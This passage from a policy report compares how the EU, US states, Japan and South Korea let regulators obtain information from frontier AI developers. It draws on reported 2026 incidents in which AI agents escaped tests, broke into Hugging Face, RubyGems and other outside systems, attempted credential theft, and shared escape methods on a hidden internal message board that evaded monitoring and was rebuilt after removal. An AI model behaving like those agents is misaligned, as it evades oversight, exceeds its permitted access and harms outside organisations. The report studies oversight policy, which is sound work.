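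The spokesman's figure is more likely to be the total, though the two accounts may differ less than they appear to. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions under Article 55, which suggests that all recipients received a common set. If almost every recipient had to answer the copyright questions, the two counts would be nearly the same.

The Commission did not name the companies in August. Virkkunen said only that they included some developers of "the most advanced" models, and that officials had left out providers they had already been in close dialogue with. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab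 incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

Little is publicly known about the companies' answers. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in early October that the Act had already forced companies to give regulators information but declined to provide details, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. On 16 November, the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes business and civil society, on its enforcement work. A week later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic among the latest developments. No fine or formal proceedings against a model provider had become public by early December.

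### The documents that the AI Office found insufficient

Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The documents concerned the summer's incidents, in which the companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems. This explanation for the letters rests on a single news report, since Constantin and Bot Mutiny both took it from Euronews, and Constantin notes that The Next Web had not verified it. The Commission has not publicly confirmed why it wrote to the companies.

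Other evidence makes the sequence plausible. At the end of July, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The officials expected further information and left open whether they would "follow up more formally". The Commission sent the requests just over three weeks later. On the day of the Euronews report, Virkkunen listed the same topics in Dublin as she had in August, so Euronews was probably describing the August letters rather than new ones.

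If the account is accurate, it is useful evidence for the on-request duty. The two companies had strong reasons to cooperate after embarrassing incidents that were widely discussed in the industry, yet the regulator still did not get the information it thought it needed. The AI Office could legally require them to answer its questions, while a government relying on voluntary promises would have had to keep asking.

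The account does not show that either company concealed anything. "Insufficient" could mean that the documents left out important facts, but it could equally mean that the companies had written them for another purpose or before finishing their own investigations. The companies may also have answered the questions they expected, while officials wanted to know about security in general. It is also unclear how much of the material was voluntary, because Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Neither the requests nor the replies are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the formal letters produced better information.

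A dispute over the Act's scope could also weaken the requests. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption leaves the AI Office without authority over the testing. The Commission may demand additional information only to assess compliance with the Act, so a company could argue that it need not answer questions about activity the Act does not cover.

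Regnier rejects that reading. He told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. The Commission's position is stronger when it asks about models already on sale, or about the security of systems that a company uses for both released and unreleased models. A question about a single test of an unreleased model, such as Corvane's, would be easiest to challenge.

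### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea also have AI laws that let officials seek information from developers. Refusing has milder consequences in both countries than in the EU.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, is mainly meant to encourage the development and use of AI. Under Article 16, the government must gather information on AI trends and analyse cases in which misuse of AI has harmed people's rights. It can then respond with guidance and advice. Article 7 requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures. Under Article 25, the AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister, may ask public bodies for documents and explanations, and may ask anyone else for cooperation where particularly necessary.

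These provisions let officials ask about a very broad range of matters, but they do not define any records that a developer must keep for them. The Act contains no penalty for refusing. In practice the Japanese power is close to a company undertaking, except that parliament wrote the promise. It may still work well where businesses value good relations with ministries. A foreign developer with little business in Japan has less reason to worry about those relations.

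South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is more specific. Under Article 40, the Ministry of Science and ICT may order an AI company to submit relevant materials when it finds or suspects a breach of certain duties, or when someone reports one. Those duties include labelling AI-generated content, managing the risks of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and protecting people affected by "high-impact" systems, such as those used in medical care or hiring. Ministry officials may also enter the company's premises and inspect its books and documents. If they confirm a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it.

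The duty's weak point is that Article 43 sets no fine for refusing to submit materials. It sets fines of up to 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, for three offences: failing to tell users they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach. If a company refused to submit materials, the ministry would have to find proof of a breach some other way, issue an order and wait for the company to ignore it. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

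| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Japan's AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials may ask for | Documentation that the Act requires, and anything else necessary to assess compliance | Materials relevant to a breach of certain duties | Cooperation in general |
| When they may ask | Whenever they need to assess compliance | After a suspicion, report or complaint | When the government's AI headquarters considers it particularly necessary |
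| What follows a refusal | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No fine for the refusal itself; officials may inspect the premises | No penalty |

The EU's August requests would also have been harder to send under the Korean rule, which requires a suspicion or a complaint first. Virkkunen's officials could ask a company how it guards its models without any sign that it was doing so badly. Korean officials, however, can go into a developer's offices and look at the records themselves. According to the Mondaq article, the AI Office can carry out inspections and interviews only for certain AI systems. When it investigates a model, it can evaluate the model directly, but it relies on the company to send internal records.

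## Mandatory reports to the regulator and publication

If developers must share information only on request, officials receive nothing until they have a reason to ask. Mandatory reports and publication provide information without a request. Supporters of confidential reports and supporters of publication agree that developers should not decide alone what to disclose, but they disagree about who should see the information.

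### The case for confidential reports

Early drafts of the EU AI Act had no rules for foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Kolt and colleagues cite this omission as an example of AI surprising regulators. If developers routinely report new capabilities and planned training runs, officials have time to prepare for them.

Kolt and colleagues also expect reporting to change how developers behave. A company that must send in its safety test results would find it harder to rush out a model with little testing. A company that is alone in reporting embarrassing findings puts itself at a disadvantage, but a legal duty would bind its competitors too. For a voluntary scheme, they suggest replacing the legal duty with a deposit, which each company would pay on joining and get back in instalments as long as it reports in good faith.

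Much of their proposal concerns who should receive what, an arrangement they call differential disclosure:

| What the developer reports | Examples | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training data, planned training runs, data centre locations, known flaws in the software behind the model | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, incidents, evidence that a model can find new software flaws or help to make a pathogen | Government, other participating developers, outside experts |
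| Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse, security standards, staff screening | Government, other participating developers, outside experts |

An incident report shared with other developers would describe what the model did but not its architecture or training data. Only developers that contribute reports would receive them. A developer could also choose which government bodies receive information, for example by sending evidence of a biological capability to a biosecurity agency but not to every department in the scheme.

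The categories overlap, as Kolt and colleagues admit. A new technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions is a safeguard that other companies could use, but it may also be what makes the model better than theirs. The proposal has no general rule for such cases. It also leaves open whether developers should report a fixed number of days before release or when a model reaches some level of capability.

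*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler arrangement, in which developers enter each frontier model in a national database before releasing it. An entry would give the model's size, the data and computing power used to build it, what it does, the results of the developer's tests, and how the developer protects and monitors it. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year, and could limit this to the most capable models in each family. The government would not use the registry to license models or set safety standards.

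Businesses that use a frontier model would have to check that it was in the registry, so a developer that failed to register would risk losing customers as well as paying a fine. McKernon and colleagues want the registry to be "pragmatically confidential", and they compare it with registries in other industries. Companies that make or import more than a tonne of a chemical in the EU each year must register it and supply safety data. American organisations that handle certain dangerous pathogens must say who has access to them, and inspectors confirm the answers.

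A requirement to register models before release would not have informed the regulator about a model like Corvane's, which employees were using every day six months before its planned release. Kolt and colleagues' proposal covers such models better because it includes current and upcoming training runs.

### The case for publication

If only officials receive a report, its value depends on whether they have the time and skill to use it. Bommasani and colleagues argue in their report for California's governor that policy should often prioritize public disclosure, because government resources are limited and because citizens, journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice a technology's harms. They accept that disclosing only to an agency or a certified auditor may sometimes be better.

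Their main historical evidence comes from the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil researchers modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

These cases show what companies can hide when nobody makes them disclose it. They are weaker evidence for choosing publication over confidential reports, which might also have exposed the research. The history of cigarette warnings better supports publication. Cigarette companies lobbied for the single line that American regulators required on packets from 1966, and fought stronger warnings. If officials had kept the evidence confidential, the companies would have had fewer people to persuade.

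Publication also helps customers. A hospital that builds a service on a model needs to know the model's risks, but a regulator is unlikely to send it a confidential file. Bommasani and colleagues expect developers to compete on safety once outsiders can compare their practices, since a company that falls short of its rivals would attract scrutiny.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, supported publication in its comments on a draft of the California report. It argues that a company will be reluctant to skip an important test if it must publicly admit it. But CDT sees limited value in a statement that a model's overall risk is "medium", because independent researchers cannot check it. Developers' tests can also mislead even when the developer acts in good faith. CDT cites the research group Epoch AI, which tested OpenAI's o3-mini on a set of mathematics problems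 and got substantially different results from OpenAI's own. CDT therefore wants developers to publish enough scientific detail for outside experts to repeat their tests.

CDT also wants developers to explain how they decide a model is safe enough to release, since outsiders cannot tell from a list of safeguards whether they are adequate. It suggests reports at regular intervals as well as at major releases. Developers now update their models often, and a series of small updates can change a model considerably even if none is large enough to prompt a new report.

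The details that make a published test useful to researchers can also help attackers, especially if the test concerns biological weapons. Legislators have mostly responded by requiring both a public summary and a confidential report.

### The federal reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on their training activities, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of adversarial tests. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Kolt and colleagues pointed out that the order left the exact contents and form of the reports open.

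The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the details in September 2024. Each quarter, companies would have had to notify the bureau of any covered training they were doing or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions, which they would have had to answer within 30 days.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had made the rule final. He could do so because Congress had not written the reporting duty into a statute.

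### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is harder to undo. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other topics, the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal deployment. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

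Any frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must also publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need only include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

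Two other kinds of report go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services. One is a summary of risks from internal use, which a large developer submits quarterly unless it chooses another reasonable schedule. The summary covers "any assessment" of those risks, so a developer that does little assessment will have little to include.

All frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police rather than the Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can also report incidents through the secure portal described on the Office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

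The incident form is short. It asks for the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a brief description and whether internal use was involved. Few events qualify, however:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
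- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The theft of a model's weights would not trigger a report if it hurt nobody. Corvane probably would not have to report its model's escape either, because the model injured nobody and escaped through a badly configured server rather than by deceiving the company. The same law's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly, to also include weight theft that leads to property damage.

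### What was left of New York's access clause

Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the bill that legislators passed in June 2025, which at first would have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and show the state's attorney general the full version on request. When the governor signed the bill that December, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed access to unredacted versions for both the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, as well as a yearly independent audit.

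Neither survived. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original provisions and replaced them with text close to California's. Developers must keep redacted information for five years, as in California, but the new text gives no official a right to see it on request. The amendment also dropped the audits and whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

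The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is stricter than California's law in a few places. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so they cannot gain time by putting off their own conclusion. To send summaries of internal risk less often than every three months, a developer needs the agreement of the new office within the Department of Financial Services that will run the scheme. But the Act defines an incident the same way as California's law, so Corvane would probably escape the duty to report incidents here as well.

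Large developers file a statement for New York's register that names their main owners and three contacts, one of whom is responsible for receiving officials' inquiries. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The Act does not require the contact to answer an inquiry or hand over documents.

The new office could recover some of the lost access by regulation. Section 1429 lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having companies provide information after an incident or submit their safety frameworks. But the section does not mention a power to request documents, so a company might challenge a regulation that created one.

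### Incident reports and model reports in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they also inform national authorities. The Code of Practice turns this phrase into deadlines for signatories, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

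- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to people's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Signatories update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. A company can therefore report an incident before it has an explanation, which addresses one of the Frontier Model Forum's complaints about early deadlines.

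The Code covers events that the two state laws omit. It requires signatories to report stolen model weights within five days, even if nobody is hurt, and Corvane's escape might qualify as a cybersecurity breach. But the Act's own definition of a serious incident does not specifically mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that it need not report a breach that caused no other serious harm.

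Model reports give the AI Office much more than a Californian transparency report would. The provider has to explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and it includes any reports from outside evaluators. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, although a provider acting in good faith may send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 working days later. Signatories generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They publish a summary only if outsiders need one to assess or reduce systemic risks.

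| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Ordinary deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Risks from internal use | Summary every three months, or on a schedule that the developer chooses | Summary every three months, or on a schedule that the office accepts | No separate periodic summary |
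| Risk assessment of a released model | Published summary | Published summary | Full report to the AI Office; published summary only where needed |
| Access to unredacted documents on request | No such clause | Dropped from the final Act | Yes, under Article 91 |

### What publication has produced so far

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, measures how much AI companies publish. The researchers give each company a point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as disclosing where its training data came from. Companies can submit their own reports, and the researchers gather public information about those that do not.

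The index's average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, according to figures that CDT cites. Bommasani and colleagues, whose lead writer also works on the index, break down the 2024 results. Developers earned 47% of the available points for disclosing risks, 31% for disclosing what they did about those risks, and 15% for disclosing how people used their models and with what effects.

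The average fell to just over 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46. Part of the fall may reflect changes in the index, which revised its indicators and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Even so, the low scores of the largest developers fit CDT's warning that companies publish less as competition grows. The index counts what a company discloses, so a high score does not show that its models are safe or that its statements are true.

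Nearly all of these disclosures were voluntary. The EU's summary of training content, which must follow a Commission template, is a better test of compulsory publication. It is meant to help copyright holders see whether developers respected their wishes and help privacy authorities judge whether personal data went into a model.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a framework for grading these summaries and uses it to review five. Four passed, and those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus received top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. By March 2026 the researchers had found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Some companies had instead included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents.

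Five summaries are too few to say much about quality, and several came from open-source developers that already favoured openness. The missing summaries are more informative. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that companies took advantage of the year in which the Commission could not yet enforce the duty. The Act's grace period covers only older models, so it does not excuse missing summaries for newer ones. The Commission sent its letters about missing summaries soon after it could impose fines. The episode suggests that a duty to publish needs enforcement as much as a duty to provide information on request does, even though anyone can see when a company has failed to publish.

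### Cost, box-ticking, redaction and attackers

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the extra cost of reporting lies mainly in passing information on, because companies already produce much of it for their own use. California and New York let a developer include the required facts in its system card, the document that many companies publish with a new model. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that small teams also managed to produce good training summaries.

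Reporting the same event to several governments adds work. New York reduced that work by copying most of California's text, and both states may accept reports that meet an equivalent federal standard if one is created. Companies with revenue above $500 million can probably manage a few summaries a year. The burden could grow if each state required something different.

Box-ticking is a more serious problem. CDT warns of "transparency-washing", in which companies make token disclosures that take little effort and give outsiders no useful information, while using up the political will for better rules. The summaries of internal risk could become such disclosures, because neither state law sets their minimum contents. The duty to comply with one's own framework may even encourage vague writing, since a company cannot easily break a promise to "consider" something. SaferAI found plenty of such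 wording before the laws existed. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this does not prevent reports that are accurate but contain little information.

CDT proposes tying each disclosure to a specific regulatory purpose and specifying what it must contain. Bommasani and colleagues add that governments should plan in advance how to analyse what they receive. The First Amendment may limit how much more American legislators can demand, because it restricts laws that compel speech. Courts are more likely to uphold a requirement to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A test score fits that description better than a company's explanation of why it considers a model safe enough, which is the disclosure CDT most wants.

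Redaction can remove the most useful parts of a published document. California and New York let developers remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the original for five years. But the developer decides what to remove, and neither law lets an official check that decision by asking for the original. New York's abandoned clause would have allowed this check with little extra work, since the developer must keep the original anyway.

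Although attackers will read whatever developers publish, Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can safely describe risks in general terms, particularly if researchers have already demonstrated them in other models. For specific weaknesses, they recommend the practice used in computer security, where the person who finds a flaw warns those who can fix it before publishing. They also argue that secrecy alone will not keep AI systems safe.

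The comparison with ordinary software works less well for some AI flaws. Bommasani and colleagues themselves note that a jailbreak for one model often works on many others, so a developer that publishes after repairing its own model may expose its competitors' models. Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model to repair them. For such flaws, the confidential report to the regulator and affected developers that Kolt and colleagues propose is safer than publication, although someone could still intercept the report or a recipient could misuse it.

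## Whether a regulator can know what to ask for, and when

The main objection to a duty to provide information on request is that a regulator cannot ask about a fact it does not suspect. Giving the regulator power to demand any document or impose larger fines would not solve this.

The objection would matter less if officials could infer what they needed to know from a company's silence. In the 1980s, economists worked out the conditions under which this is possible.

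### What a regulator can infer from silence

Two papers from 1981 suggest that an outsider can infer a great deal. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, both considered a seller who knows how good a product is and buyers who do not. The seller may keep quiet but cannot lie, because buyers can check a claim or punish a false one. Under these conditions, buyers can infer from a seller's silence that the news is bad.

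The same reasoning can apply to developers and a regulator. Suppose ten developers have each tested how well a model can hack. The scores run from 1 (harmless) to 10 (very dangerous), with one developer at each score. The regulator knows that all ten have results, and it assumes that any developer that doesn't report has the average score of those that don't report.

1. If nobody reports, the regulator assumes a score of 5.5 for everyone. The developers with scores of 1 to 5 look worse than they are, so they report.
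2. The silent group now has scores of 6 to 10, with an average of 8. The developers at 6 and 7 report.
3. The remaining three average 9, so the developer at 8 reports.
4. The last two average 9.5, so the developer at 9 reports.

Only the most dangerous model is left, and the regulator knows its score without having asked.

In Ronald Dye's model in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), investors cannot tell whether a manager has received any information, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one who has no news. A regulator of frontier AI is often in the investors' position, because it does not know which tests a company has run or what happened during them.

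Suppose that 30 out of 100 developers hold an adverse finding and stay silent. Of the other 70, half volunteer a clean report and half say nothing, perhaps because they never ran the test or saw no reason to write. Of the 65 silent developers, 30 have an adverse finding. That is 46%, well above the 30% for developers in general, so silence is a reason for concern. But a regulator that assumed every silent developer had an adverse finding would be wrong about 35 of the 65.

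The result depends heavily on how many of the developers without an adverse finding come forward:

| Share of the other 70 that volunteer a clean report | Silent developers | Chance that a silent developer has an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30% |
| Half | 65 | 46% |
| 90% | 37 | 81% |
| All | 30 | 100% |

If the law made every developer file a report, even one line saying that it had found nothing, a missing report would be suspicious again. A request can achieve the same for a single test, provided officials know which test to name. When they ask whether a company has run that test and what it found, the company cannot lawfully stay silent, and even an answer that it never ran the test is useful.

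All three papers also assume that whoever holds evidence of a problem knows they have it. But a developer may have the evidence only in logs that nobody has read, in which case it has nothing to report until someone makes it check them.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Developers, officials and the public learned of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents at quite different speeds.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Notice to the Commission | Publication | What might have brought the facts out sooner |
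|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Before OpenAI's announcement | 16 July by Hugging Face, which did not know the culprit; 21 July by OpenAI | A duty to report earlier failures of containment |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | By 30 July | Before Anthropic's announcement | 30 July | A reporting duty if Anthropic noticed early; otherwise a request to search old logs |
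| OpenAI and the German wiki | 11 May–2 July | Weeks before 5 September | Accounts conflict | Early September, by researchers | A reporting duty that covers incidents without proven harm, or a general request |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | From 11 May | Unclear | No formal report by 18 September | 12 May by RubyGems, which did not know the culprit; 11 September by researchers | A general request in August, by a few weeks at most |

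Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the company's discovery to 20 July. OpenAI told the Commission before going public the next day, so a legal deadline could hardly have produced faster notice. The Commission could not have requested information sooner either, because its power to do so began only on 2 August and officials had no particular reason to suspect OpenAI.

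However, there had been an earlier warning inside OpenAI. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, summarises a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. Several copies of the model had turned an internal tool for distributing code into a message board, where they shared ways of breaking out of the test environment. The company's monitoring missed this for roughly two months, until unusually heavy traffic caused an outage. OpenAI then wiped the board and fixed the weaknesses behind it. A model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days, and the sharing that followed eventually led to the Hugging Face incident.

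If OpenAI had been required to report the message board on discovering it, officials might have heard about the problem before anyone outside the company was hurt. No existing law clearly required such a report. A regulator's request would have revealed the board only if it had asked about containment failures in general, since nobody outside OpenAI could have known the board existed.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If the company noticed the breaches as they happened, the Commission would have learned of them in the spring under a five-day reporting deadline. If the company found them only in July when reviewing old tests, the five days would not have started until then,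 and an earlier request to search the logs would have been more useful.

OpenAI's leaders knew about the German wiki incident for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites Reuters. From May to July, OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a disused site for software developers, to leave each other results and hints. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, a report by the news agency EFE published by Swissinfo.

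Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI formally reported the wiki incident to the EU. The Next Web says it did, while Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says it did not. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but in the remarks EFE quotes, he did not say which incident it concerned. He may have meant the report on Hugging Face. He also declined to say when the report arrived.

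Either way, the case supports a standing duty to report with a lower threshold. OpenAI knew what had happened, but it was unclear whether any deadline applied because the agents had stolen nothing and caused no proven damage. A general request in August about agents accessing outside systems should also have revealed the incident, if OpenAI answered truthfully.

RubyGems, which distributes code for the programming language Ruby, waited the longest for an explanation. On 11 May, agents began flooding it with malicious packages, and it had to suspend new sign-ups for several days. Four months later, the non-profit Nightingale Collective traced the attack to OpenAI. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed "oai" as their author, and the agents had fetched 49 of the same files as the agents on the German wiki, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems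 Package Manager*.

Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey report in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* that, according to the researchers, the agents also tried to steal users' credentials through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they were carrying out "benign tasks". It said publicly that it could not confirm the attempt to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be.

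In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes that OpenAI, which did not tell RubyGems about the attack, either could not find it in its own logs, even after the other two incidents, or knew about it and kept quiet. An outsider in Dye's model cannot tell these two possibilities apart. A reporting duty would have helped only if OpenAI knew about the attack, whereas a request to search the logs for unauthorised access to outside systems could have helped in either case. But if the Commission had sent such a request on 3 August with three weeks to reply, the answer would have been due on 24 August, only 18 days before the researchers published.

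OpenAI's agents also gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, an incident that Bot Mutiny lists in its tracker. The difficulty was partly jurisdictional, since none of the European, Californian or New York reporting duties would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. To learn the facts sooner, Australian officials would have needed their own power to demand them, a foreign regulator willing to share them, or a developer that volunteered them.

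### Whether the AI Act covers testing before release

Even when officials know what to ask, they may lack the legal authority to ask it. Most of the 2026 incidents took place during tests, which the AI Act's exemption for research and development may put outside the Commission's authority.

Küsters argues that the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market, but the agents' attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model in an internal test. He considers the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, he points out that independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft.

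Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He called it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent had escaped from a test. The New Indian Express reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also say the current rules leave out the testing phase.

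The Commission has given different answers. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes its broadest claim, that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. According to Bot Mutiny, an unnamed official gave Euronews a narrower answer, close to Regnier's, that the Act becomes enforceable only once a model has escaped from a test and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

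The text of the Act partly supports each side. Article 55 supports the Commission because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. The exclusion for testing also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that an escape turns a closed test into a real-world one. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and a break-in hardly fits that definition. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around the moment of sale, so applying its powers to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

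The Hugging Face case is easier for the Commission than most. The European Digital SME Alliance, a trade association, notes that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI has said that an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible, but its duties as Sol's provider applied anyway. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) also argues that the incident was reportable, but that later ones may not be. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Commission's broad reading could lead to its first legal fights with the companies.

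The Commission's two positions would let it ask for information at different times. If the Act applies only once an escape has affected the EU market, the Commission could ask about Hugging Face but might have no authority over the message board that came before it. If the duties cover a model's whole life, officials could ask, before anything goes wrong, how a company contains its tests. The first reading is easier to defend in court, but it gives the regulator very little early warning.

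The Code of Practice may partly fill the gap. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that officials check whether companies keep the commitments they made in it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, promised to reassess risks after serious incidents. Meta did not sign the code, so officials could not hold it to those commitments.

### Internal use that leaves no outside trace

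The agents that attacked RubyGems left their packages on a public site, but a model that writes training code inside its developer's network may leave nothing an outsider could find.

A regulator could miss much of a company's internal use of AI models, partly because of how it words its question. Charnock and colleagues' proposals on internal deployment define an internally deployed model by its tasks, such as AI research, producing training data, running evaluations and maintaining core infrastructure. The definition includes models that are also on sale. A regulator that asked only about unreleased models would therefore not learn about a public model that staff had given access to the company's training systems.

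The EU Code requires each model report to describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But Charnock and colleagues warn that reports tied to a release can leave out ongoing research that does not contribute to that model. They propose a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce. A report after each significant change is more informative, but it depends on the developer noticing the change.

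The full list of proposed disclosures is long, so the researchers pick four that they think offer large benefits at little cost or risk to companies:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for in its models, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones, for example in hacking
- what safeguards apply to the internal models
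- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

These questions weaken the main objection to requests. An official can ask all four without suspecting anything, because every frontier developer that uses its own models for research should have an answer. But the official would not learn when the answers change. A company might say in March that experts review every change to its training process, then end those reviews in April. Unless the law required the company to report this, the regulator would find out only the next time it asked.

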